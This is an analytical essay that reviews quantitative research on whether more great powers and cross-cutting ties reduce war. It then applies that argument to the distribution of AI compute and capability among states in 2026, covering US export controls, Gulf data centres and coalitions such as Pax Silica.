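Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, compared regional systems from the history of Europe, Asia and Hawaii. He described each system with 33 variables, including its number of poles, and took his data on wars from older collections by Richardson and Quincy Wright. He then used factor analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together. Multipolarity was in the same group as the number of members and the incidence of war, so systems with more poles tended to have more wars. Wayman quotes Haas as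 finding that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". On that evidence, extra powers make wars more frequent but shorter, which supports at most half of Deutsch and Singer's conclusion.

The evidence is thin, though. Haas's sample was small for the number of variables, and he called one of the runs behind this finding technically unsatisfactory. He also could not separate the effect of having more poles from the effect of having more states. Wayman suspects that Haas classified his systems by impression, without saying whether "bipolar" referred to power or to alignment.

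Bueno de Mesquita's pairs of alliance clusters come closer to the count that Deutsch and Singer had in mind. Wayman reports that in the twentieth century the number of pairs had a correlation of 0.32 with the amount of war in the following five years. The change in the number of pairs over the previous five years had a correlation of 0.52. Correlations run from −1 to 1. Squaring them gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 10 and 27 per cent here. Deutsch and Singer's argument implies negative correlations, but both of these are positive.

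Vasquez thinks the number of pairs rose mainly because new states appeared, not because blocs broke up. New states often challenge the existing order, and they have to establish a territory. India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947 and were fighting over Kashmir by October. In Bueno de Mesquita's nineteenth-century data, the correlation between the change in pairs and the outbreak of wars involving major powers was −0.25. Deutsch and Singer predicted a negative correlation, but chance could easily explain one this small.

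This is only a partial defense of the argument. New states are additional independent actors, and if they bring territorial disputes with them, then adding actors creates a risk of conflict that counting pairs leaves out. The defense is stronger for an established state that grows strong enough to count as a pole, because it already has its borders.

Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich recalculated the number of poles in a way that gave small states less influence. They counted only clusters that contained at least one major power, then added the major powers that belonged to no cluster. According to Wayman, their results supported the political scientist George Liska's view that the mere number of independent actors may not matter much.

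### How unequally the powers share capabilities

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) studied the major powers from 1820 to 1965 to see whether war depends on how unequally they share military and industrial capabilities. They measured this inequality rather than counting poles. Their index, CON, is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers. It is 0 if all the powers have equal shares and 1 if one power has everything.

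"Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965" (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) is best known for finding that there was less war in the nineteenth century when the powers were more equal, but less war in the twentieth when capabilities were more concentrated.

Nearly four decades of further research did not settle the matter. In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) note one book's claim that the power-concentration index CON was the most potent single predictor of conflict between states, but they find the results inconsistent overall. They fault the theories connecting the index to war rather than the index itself. They think these theories are mostly implausible or illogical, so researchers had no good reason to expect a particular result.

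CON is also a poor test of whether two powers are safer than several, because it can give nearly the same score to a system with one dominant state and a system with two leading states. Five powers with shares of 52, 12, 12, 12 and 12 per cent score 0.40, while five with shares of 40, 40, 7, 7 and 6 per cent score 0.41. In practice the problem was smaller than this example suggests, since from 1815 to 1965 CON had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of capabilities that the two strongest powers held.

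### Wayman on power and alignment

Wayman tested power and alignment separately. He finished and circulated his theory before analysing any data, which makes it less likely that he fitted the theory to the results. His sample was the major powers from 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight at any time. He measured polarity every five years, but moved three of the readings to 1913, 1938 and 1946 to avoid distortions from the world wars. He then totalled the nation-months of war in the five years after each reading, counting two states fighting for ten months as twenty.

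He called a year bipolar in power if the two strongest states had more than half of all the major powers' capabilities. The results were:

| | Multipolar in power | Bipolar in power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 34% | 66% |
| Share of wars that began | 27% | 73% |
| Proportion of those wars that were of high magnitude | three-quarters | one-quarter |
| Share of all high-magnitude wars (calculated from the rows above) | about 53% | about 47% |

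Wars broke out a little over a quarter less often per year under power multipolarity than under power bipolarity, but large wars broke out about twice as often. The difference in the number of wars could be due to chance. The difference in their size is more striking, and it is the opposite of what Haas and Rosecrance expected. It shrank when Wayman changed the cutoff for large wars or for multipolar years, but it stayed in the same direction.

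This counts against the claim that war becomes less intense as powers multiply. But both world wars fall in the multipolar column, and no other war in the sample was nearly as large. Nation-months also depend on how many states join a war as well as how long it lasts. Eight states fighting for four years produce 384 nation-months, and two states fighting for the same time produce 96, however many people die.

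To measure alignment, Wayman defined a bloc as a set of major powers that all had defence pacts with one another. He counted each bloc as one pole and each remaining major power as another, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. In 1955 the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc. If China and the Soviet Union formed another, the five major powers made two poles, a ratio of 0.4. A ratio of 1 means there were no blocs.

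In the twentieth century, changes in this ratio correlated at −0.56 with later changes in the amount of war. When the blocs loosened, less war tended to follow, as Deutsch and Singer's argument from cross-cutting ties implies. The relationship accounts for just under a third of the variation and is based on only about a dozen five-year periods.

The correlation between an increase in the ratio and the amount of war that followed was positive in the nineteenth century (0.31) and negative in the twentieth (−0.48). Blocs were breaking up before nineteenth-century wars and forming before twentieth-century ones. In 1968, Singer and Small had found a similar difference using other measures, so it is probably not just a product of Wayman's formula.

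Wayman suggests that rising hostility could have produced the nineteenth-century result. A government that expected war might leave its bloc to bargain with several possible allies. The same hostility would make war more likely, so looser blocs would seem dangerous even if they had a calming effect. He could not check this because he had no measure of hostility.

Vasquez thinks the alliances themselves had changed. Nineteenth-century governments more often used them to agree on how to handle major issues, or to limit any war that broke out. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, was particularly good at this. After he left office in 1890, Kaiser Wilhelm II's alliances looked more threatening and provoked counter-alliances and arms races. By Jack Levy's count, alliances preceded 25 per cent of wars in the nineteenth century and 60 per cent in the twentieth. The rise fits Vasquez's account,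 but it would also occur if governments had more alliances in the twentieth century.

If the purpose of an alliance matters this much, we can't tell whether a system is safe by counting its blocs, because a pact among rivals to manage a dispute reduces the number of poles just as a pact to fight one of them does.

### A curve that disappeared

Michael Wallace (1973) tried to measure cross-cutting itself in *Alliance Polarization, Cross-Cutting, and International War, 1815-1964*. He combined data on alliances, diplomatic representation and membership of intergovernmental organisations, and used a statistical technique to place closely connected states near each other on a map. He then measured how far the map split into clusters and how many ties ran between them.

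Wallace found that the relationship between alliance structure and war was strongly curved, not linear. Charles Kegley and Gregory Raymond later reported a similar pattern, with large and severe wars when alliances were either extremely flexible or extremely rigid. This is plausible because an attacker may expect its victim to stand alone when no one has made firm commitments, while every quarrel involves everyone when there are two rigid camps. If the curve were real, Deutsch and Singer would be right that tight blocs are dangerous but wrong that loosening them further always helps.

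Wallace had advised caution and urged others to repeat the study. Moul repeated it for 1815–1976 in *Polarization, Polynomials, and War* (1993) and found no relationship of any shape between polarisation and the number, severity or magnitude of wars.

Curves are easy to find in data like these because a curve, unlike a straight line, can bend to fit a few extreme periods, such as the two world wars. Moul's result means that Wallace's curve is not a reliable guide to how much polarisation is safe. It does not prove that polarisation has no effect, since with so few large wars a real effect could go undetected.

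### Why the studies disagree

Researchers who use the word "polarisation" are often measuring different things. Wayman compared eight published indicators of alignment with his own. As Singer and Small's measure of how many states belonged to alliances rose, Bueno de Mesquita's number of poles fell and his measure of how tight the poles were rose. Indicators that covered only the major powers agreed much better. When every state is included, tiny clusters, such as Finland and Mongolia, can obscure changes among the great powers.

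A study restricted to the major powers could miss the quarrels that drew them into war. Manus Midlarsky examined whether serious disputes were accumulating before each world war. When he counted only disputes between major powers, they began and ended at about the same rate. Once he included states such as Serbia, Romania and Belgium, the system looked very unstable.

Scholars also disagree about which years were multipolar. Levy treats the whole period from 1815 to 1945 as multipolar, while Wayman finds many years of power bipolarity within it. Vasquez thinks Levy's classification is plausible if the period is compared with others since 1495, but in that case Levy and Wayman are testing different claims.

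Even an agreed list of alliances may be a poor guide to alignment. Alan Sabrosky found that when a state went to war, its allies stayed neutral more often than not. Some pacts were also more likely to be broken than kept, especially neutrality pacts between a major and a minor power. Governments know this, so states formally divided into two blocs may not see themselves that way.

There are also too few wars to test the argument reliably. Vasquez cites a count of only 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, most of which were not general wars. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, writes that general wars have occurred at least once or twice a century since 1500. A study of 150 years may therefore contain two or three, and reclassifying one can change the result. Levy also finds that great-power wars became rarer but more severe over the long term. Anything else that changed steadily over the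 same centuries will seem to explain both changes.

Waltz's evidence has the same weakness. He compared the multipolar systems before the two world wars with the bipolar Cold War, and Ted Hopf, a political scientist, objects that these are very few cases. Hopf examined Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the system's polarity changed but its level of instability did not. He attributes the instability to the balance between offence and defence, including military technology, how easily a conqueror could add captured resources to its own, and leaders' beliefs about strategy. If Hopf is right, changes in weapons, which Deutsch and Singer left out, may matter more than the number of powers.

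The direction of cause is also unclear, since governments make alliances partly because they expect war. Britain promised to defend Poland in March 1939 because Germany had just occupied Prague and seemed likely to attack again. In the data, that promise appears as a tightening of alignments shortly before a war, although fear of the war caused the tightening. Wayman recognised this and warned against treating his correlations as proof of cause. To establish cause, he would have needed a measure of something that affected alliances but did not directly affect war, and he had none.

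### Networks of trade, treaties and votes

More recent studies look at the pattern of ties between states instead of the number of blocs. They also address a weakness in older work on trade and war, which usually treated each pair of states as independent of the others. If A breaks an agreement with B and C, the two breaks are not independent. Yonatan Lupu and Vincent Traag complained that scholars had "assumed independence in order to study interdependence". *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* (Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2018) cites their work among studies that found less conflict between members of the same community, a group of states with dense ties to one another.

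*Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2014) measures how far the whole world divides into such communities. For each year from 1949 to 2000, it combines three kinds of tie between states: trade, shared membership of intergovernmental organisations, and both being democracies. The measure builds on modularity, which compares the ties inside groups with the number expected by chance. A computer searches for the grouping with the highest score.

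In the earlier example, six states have two friends each. If they form two closed camps of three, all six friendships lie inside a camp and modularity is 0.5. If they form a ring, any division into groups separates some friends, and the highest possible modularity is about 0.17. The difference comes entirely from the ties between groups, which makes modularity a better test of premise 2 than a count of pairs.

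Cranmer and colleagues compared how divided the world was in one year with the number of new violent conflicts per pair of states in the next. The correlation was 0.69, so more conflict tended to follow years of greater division. A model that used only division and the previous year's conflict accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation, compared with about 46 per cent for a model that used the usual measures of alliances and capabilities but not division.

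One of those usual measures was Moul's ratio of major-power alliance groups to major powers, which is close to Wayman's. In a model without the network measure, a rise in the ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 was associated with about a quarter fewer new conflicts, which supports Deutsch and Singer. Adding the network measure shrank the effect to about 6 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. Ties between groups may therefore matter more than the number of groups. The two measures may also reflect the same trend over time, and 52 years of data are not enough to separate them with confidence.

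The correlation of 0.69 probably overstates the effect. The number of states rose from 72 to 191, which raised the number of pairs from 2,556 to 18,145. If the number of new conflicts had stayed the same, the rate per pair would still have fallen by about 86 per cent. Jackson and Nei's figures have the same problem. Trade and joint memberships also grew over this period, so part of the correlation may come from two unrelated trends.

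Cranmer and colleagues also checked the order of events and found that past division helped to predict conflict for up to seven years, but past conflict did not help to predict division. This makes it less likely that the link arose because wars destroyed trade and memberships. A common cause is still possible, and the researchers claim only that the timing is consistent with a causal effect. Shared democracy contributed little to the result, so trade and organisations seem to account for most of it.

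Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov found less comforting results for 1970–1990. They looked for communities of states in two datasets, one of votes and speeches at the United Nations and the other of bilateral agreements on science, military procedures, raw materials, fisheries and telecommunications. They then estimated the chance of a serious conflict between each pair of states, allowing for shared borders, trade, relative strength and other influences.

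| Relationship between states | Change in the odds of conflict |
|---|---|
| Belonging to the same community in UN votes and speeches | About 45% lower |
| Belonging to the same community of bilateral cooperation | No clear change |
| Bridging several communities of bilateral cooperation | About 80% higher |

The finding on votes and speeches may mean little more than that states with similar aims seldom fight. Greece and Turkey were one exception. In 1974 they voted more alike than any other two NATO members, yet their aircraft fought each other that year during the Cyprus crisis.

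The bridging states matter more for Deutsch and Singer's argument because they look like the go-betweens expected to calm a divided system. Pomeroy and colleagues found that these states had more conflict, and offer two possible reasons for the weak record of cooperation. Governments often sign agreements to manage disputes they already have, and states that deal with each other more have more to quarrel over. Either reason would weaken the inference that more pairs of states lead to more restraint.

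The study did not test whether a bridging state reduces conflict between the states it connects. Such a state could prevent a war between two camps and still have more disputes of its own. *Triangulating War* (2018) reports that Han Dorussen and Hugh Ward found that indirect links through networks of intergovernmental organisations make conflict between two states less likely, particularly when their diplomatic ties are weak.

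The same paper discusses an argument by Skyler Cranmer and Bruce Desmarais that conflicts tend not to form closed triangles. If A and C are both fighting B, they are unlikely to be fighting each other. This fits structural balance theory, but it is ambiguous evidence for premise 2. A shared enemy may lead A and C to set aside their own quarrel, as a cross-cutting tie should. It may also put them in one camp against B, a step towards the two camps the theory predicts.

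### What survives of each premise

Premise 1, that more actors create more possible pairs, is arithmetic and needs no historical support. Its weakness is that new actors can bring new disputes, as they seem to have done after decolonisation.

The evidence supports a narrower form of Premise 2. Ties between groups have been associated with less conflict since 1949, but none of these studies shows that more great powers produce such ties. The ties may also fail when states need them most. Kjell Skjelsbaek found that countries shared fewer memberships of intergovernmental organisations in the period before they went to war. Either losing the memberships removed a restraint, or governments gave them up because relations were already failing.

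Premise 3, that more actors leave less attention for each rival, has had no proper test, because none of these studies measures attention. The nearest evidence concerns pairs of major powers that confronted each other repeatedly. Peter Wallensteen found sixteen such pairs between 1816 and 1976, and Vasquez reports that twelve of them fought a war. This is the expected pattern if danger builds up between states preoccupied with each other, but deep hostility could explain both the confrontations and the wars.

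The evidence on premise 4 concerns the effects of arms races and gives little indication of whether extra powers would slow them. Wallace found that 11 of 15 serious disputes between states led to war when an arms race was under way, compared with 2 of 65 when there was none. Most of this relationship disappeared when Paul Diehl changed the index of arms races, added cases, and removed seventeen cases connected with the world wars or with wars already in progress. Vasquez considers these changes too extensive to show that arms races are harmless. Diehl also found that 77 per cent of wars were not preceded by an arms race. Slowing arms races might therefore prevent some wars between equals but leave most other wars unaffected. Nobody has found the minimum share of attention that premise 4 depends on.

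The historical record gives the least support to premise 5, the argument's conclusion. Wayman found slightly fewer wars in multipolar years, but Haas found more in multipolar systems. Wayman's evidence also suggests that wars are less intense when two powers dominate. One possible reason is that additional great powers can either shorten a war or enlarge it. Yoshinobu Yamamoto and Stuart Bremer found that a war usually ended quickly if major powers joined only one side, with the Crimean War as the chief exception, but became more severe if they joined both.

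## Which states are independent AI powers

A state is a pole in AI if it is capable, independent of any patron and important enough to hold the leading states' attention. In late 2026 only the United States and China clearly meet all three tests, though China has about a seventh of the American computing power. The European Union comes next closest, mainly because of its market and its chip-making equipment. The United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia all have something the leading states want, but they rely on chips or models that the United States can withhold.

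### Who has the computing power

Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so computing power, or "compute", is the usual measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate the American share of AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent.

Figures for the other candidates are patchier. A Hindi explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live gives India 1.6 per cent. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* puts the EU below 5 per cent, but uses an older series in which China has 14 or 15 per cent. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports Stanford University's counts of data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the very large projects announced by countries outside the US, China and Europe.

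| | Share of AI compute | Data centres, 2025 | Announced gigawatt-scale projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 5,427 | – |
| China | about 10% | 449 | – |
| EU | under 5% (older series) | 529 in Germany alone | – |
| United Kingdom | – | 523 | – |
| India | 1.6% | – | 5 GW |
| UAE | – | – | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 3.5 GW |

The data-centre counts in the middle column are a poor measure of AI capacity. Britain has more data centres than China, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's role in AI supercomputing as marginal. The last column lists planned projects, some of which will probably never be built at full size.

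A country also does not necessarily control the AI resources located there. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is in other countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and distinguishes those a country holds through companies based there from those it holds through work done on its soil. Switzerland holds nine positions through companies and one through local work, while Vietnam holds one through companies and four through local work. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of position shows that the government is in control. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American owner.

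### The effective number of poles

A standard way to turn shares into a count is the effective number of poles:

*N* = 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²),

where each *s* is one state's share of the total. Five states with a fifth each give 1/(5 × 0.04), or 5. If one of the five has almost everything, *N* is close to 1. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament.

For compute, the American share contributes 0.72², or 0.518, and the Chinese share contributes 0.01. The remaining 18 per cent adds 0.032 if a single state holds it all and almost nothing if it is spread across many states. So *N* lies between 1.78 and 1.89.

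*N* is also falling. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that quotes Epoch's yearly figures, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The 78 per cent share gives an *N* of 1.5 to 1.6, however the other states divide the rest. By contrast, Semafor's *The global AI race is increasingly multipolar* covered a Boston Consulting Group argument in December 2024 that middle powers were reshaping the field.

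More middle powers cannot change this by themselves. If one state has 72 per cent, *N* stays below 1/0.72², or 1.93, even if a hundred others share the remainder. For *N* to reach three, the American share would have to fall to 58 per cent or less.

If every state except the two leaders pooled its compute in one bloc, *N* would fall from 1.89 to 1.78, because merging increases concentration. Yet the bloc would have more compute than China, and most people would call it a third pole. *N* measures how evenly states share a resource, on the assumption that each state acts alone.

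Other measures give different answers:

| Measure | Shares or amounts | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2022 | US 72%, China 10% | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI computing hubs, by operator | US 87, China 39, Europe 6 | 1.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | US 59, China 35, South Korea 8 | 2.2 |
| Leading researchers | US and China together nearly 70% | 3–4, if those two are equal |
| Private investment, 2025 | US $286 billion, China $12.4 billion | 1.1 |
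| AI patents | China 74%, US 12% | 1.7–1.8 |

The rows for hubs, models and investment cover only the countries listed, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. The figures for hubs come from GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, those for models and investment from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), those for researchers from Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, and those for patents from La Nación.

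*N* is almost the same for patents as for compute, even though the two leaders swap places, so *N* alone does not show who is ahead. The investment row overstates American dominance because the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. Talent is the best evidence for a multipolar world, but researchers can move, and many who trained in India or Europe work for American companies. A government therefore cannot rely on them as it can on a power station.

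Supply-chain position does not fit the formula. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are key suppliers of the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If a product needs five suppliers and any one of them can stop production, each of the five has a veto, however small its share of the revenue. By this measure there are many AI powers, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands rank above Britain, India and both Gulf states.

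However, a veto counts for less if another government can prevent its use. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence.

### How independent China is

China's best models are close to the American ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Stanford's figures from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. That gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan also cites an estimate that the overall American lead is about six and a half months.

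Those Chinese models depend partly on foreign hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which could provide a quarter of China's capacity by the end of 2026, according to a forecast reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

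Washington can therefore slow China down. But after four years of export controls, it still cannot decide what Chinese developers build or release. China passes the independence test because that test is whether another state can overrule it, though it passes by a narrower margin than one would expect from its models.

### Where the other five fall short

France's Mistral is the best-known model developer outside the United States and China. It is expanding into renting out European compute and hosting other companies' models, and Brookings observes that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China, but its models are still not as good as the best from those two countries. The gap is partly due to scale, since the United States and China account for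 nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch's model database.

The EU matters to the US and China for other reasons. Large American technology companies have changed their behavior to keep access to its market, and nobody can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". That seems slightly too harsh for the purpose here, since Washington has to plan around rules that American companies must obey. The EU is best described as an independent power in product regulation that relies on others for models and chips.

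**The United Kingdom.** Britain has strong researchers and close ties to Washington. Even so, the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from London, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*.

**India.** India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and could have 10 by 2030, according to ABP Live. It also has a very large technical workforce. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion of the investment, and Indian chip production is only starting. ABP Live cites experts who warn that India could end up hosting foreign systems instead of building its own. The United States and China still have some reason to pay attention to India, because both want its many customers.

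**The UAE and Saudi Arabia** have money, cheap energy and big plans. A 2024 Semafor article reported doubts about whether they could attract enough skilled people to sustain their own model developers. They are stronger as investors and as hosts for AI chips, but whether that makes them independent depends on what Washington can still control once the chips are in the Gulf.

### The access cut of June 2026

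On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department inadvertently tested other countries' independence in AI. It used export controls to bar the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it had received no specific details of the security concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

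Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) take the episode as a reminder that much of the world gets frontier AI at the US government's discretion. Washington also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

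The order treated US allies and rivals alike. China had its own near-frontier models to fall back on, but Britain, India and the Gulf states did not. The later reversal restored access but did not make any country more independent, because the same government made both decisions.

The bluntness of the cutoff restrained Washington somewhat, because American customers lost access too. That restraint may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Once such controls exist, Washington could cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans.

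### American chips in the Gulf

A state that hosts a large data centre is in a better position than one that only subscribes to an American model, because chips that have already been delivered keep working. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the superpowers as one of four approaches for middle powers, and the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi fits that approach. But data centres need new chips every few years to stay competitive, and the supplier can attach conditions to each delivery.

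An American rule of 16 November 2026 restricts remote access to US AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China, Russia and about twenty other countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Operators that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports.

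An Emirati or Saudi data centre that runs on American chips needs Washington's permission to take on a sizeable Chinese customer. The US government can therefore overrule the Emirati or Saudi government on whether to deal with both rivals, which is the most important question for a state between them. The United States pays attention to these data centres as places to control, much as it did to Cuba in 1962.

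Gulf governments have some leverage in return. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so those companies need outside money. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Still, the companies can seek funding elsewhere more easily than Gulf states can find another supplier of frontier chips.

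### Creating a pole by pooling

Middle powers that cannot pass the tests alone might pass them together. ECFR proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would fund joint research into cheaper routes to frontier AI, including bets on robotics. They would also share computing sites. The EU would open its planned "gigafactories", which could each hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, to partners that pay and offer access to their own machines. The members would offer the results to poorer countries that now choose between American and Chinese systems.

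In Hindustan Times, the investor Anirudh Suri argues for smaller groups and gives India, France and Japan as his main example. India would bring talent and start-ups, France low-carbon compute and Japan precision hardware. The group would keep a shared reserve of computing capacity, much like an oil reserve, and could credibly threaten to switch to openly available models and chip designs if Washington restricted access to models or chips. In September 2026 President Macron proposed a larger group, inviting India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and money in a "third way".

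Cost is the obvious objection. GZERO Media cites an estimate that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. Five American companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would reach the same sum in under eight months. The EU's gigafactory tender, opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. The combined €30 billion equals about two weeks of the American companies' spending. The first sites should open around mid-2028.

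A new pole would need independence as well as money, and pooled data centres full of Nvidia chips would have the same weakness as those in the Gulf. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington could respond to an independent coalition by placing licence conditions on such chips.

Members of a bloc must also act together, and Suri concedes that each has an incentive to leave and make its own deal with a superpower. Supporters cite Airbus, which European countries built to compete with American aircraft makers. Brookings compares it with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure that never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivering a product and customers with binding orders, whereas Gaia-X had a standards association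 and little capital.

Brookings therefore sets a lower goal, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the software as well as its price. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the scheme. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even one per cent of that would be twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. The purpose is to keep a choice of suppliers and enough bargaining power to prevent dependence from becoming subordination, which a state could do without being a pole.

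### Bottlenecks and cheap models instead

Another reply to the cost objection is that a middle power does not need a frontier model. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, advises such countries to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. Chatham House likewise suggests becoming indispensable in one segment of the supply chain. Liu (2026) considers AI independence unattainable and proposes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that countries combine complementary strengths instead.

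Controlling a bottleneck gives a state leverage, but using it can be self-defeating. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, it would hurt its own largest technology company, and its customers would work harder on replacements. The threat is most useful for securing something specific, such as continued access to models. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, comes close to this view when it advises liberal democracies to help the United States beat China and insist on access in return. Countries that followed this advice would have influence in Washington, but they would belong to the American camp and so would not be independent powers in Deutsch and Singer's sense.

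A state could instead use cheap open models. Chinese companies publish near-frontier models that anyone can download and run, and no government can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. Brookings accepts that their availability weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. But the state would still depend on China for the next version, and Chinese developers worry that Washington may restrict their open models. The models may also not be good enough for defence. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, significantly weaker than recent American models in cyber capabilities.

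How well these substitutes work depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy and his colleagues use these two factors to sort possible futures. Fast progress with a large gap produces what they call "Chokepoint World", in which the United States has both the means and the motive to ration its best systems. A middle power's best protection may then be a place in the supply chain that Washington cannot do without. The other three futures, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", involve slower progress, a smaller gap or both. Winter-Levy and his colleagues judge that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every case.

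A small gap between the best models and those anyone can download would make middle powers safer, because losing access to an American model would do them little harm. But it would not necessarily make them poles, because every other state could download the same models, and the advantage would go to whoever had the most chips to run them on.

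## Whether AI ties cut across the US–China divide

States too dependent to count as poles may still help keep the peace, because Wayman's go-betweens need not be strong. For premise 2 of the 1964 argument to hold in AI, governments that side with Washington on one question must side with Beijing on another. Washington and Beijing must also care about losing the resulting ties.

The United States and China each founded an international group on AI between December 2025 and July 2026. Comparing the membership lists is a natural first step in checking whether countries have AI ties to both.

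### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

Pax Silica is a group of states, led by the US State Department, that cooperate on everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips, data centres and models. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January and India in February. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

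The EU took longer to join Pax Silica. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026) reported that in March 2026 member governments refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining, at a time when the EU was reconsidering its dependence on American technology. By late June the Commission had joined, along with Germany and the Netherlands, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

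Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* take on few obligations. They "encourage" partnerships and "intend" to cooperate more closely, but they promise no money and accept no penalties. Two passages could matter in practice. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, and they acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies for protecting sensitive technologies. The declaration does not mention China or bar signatories from joining another body.

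A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed on a definition of sensitive technology, which includes anything that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military advantage, and proposed five working groups.

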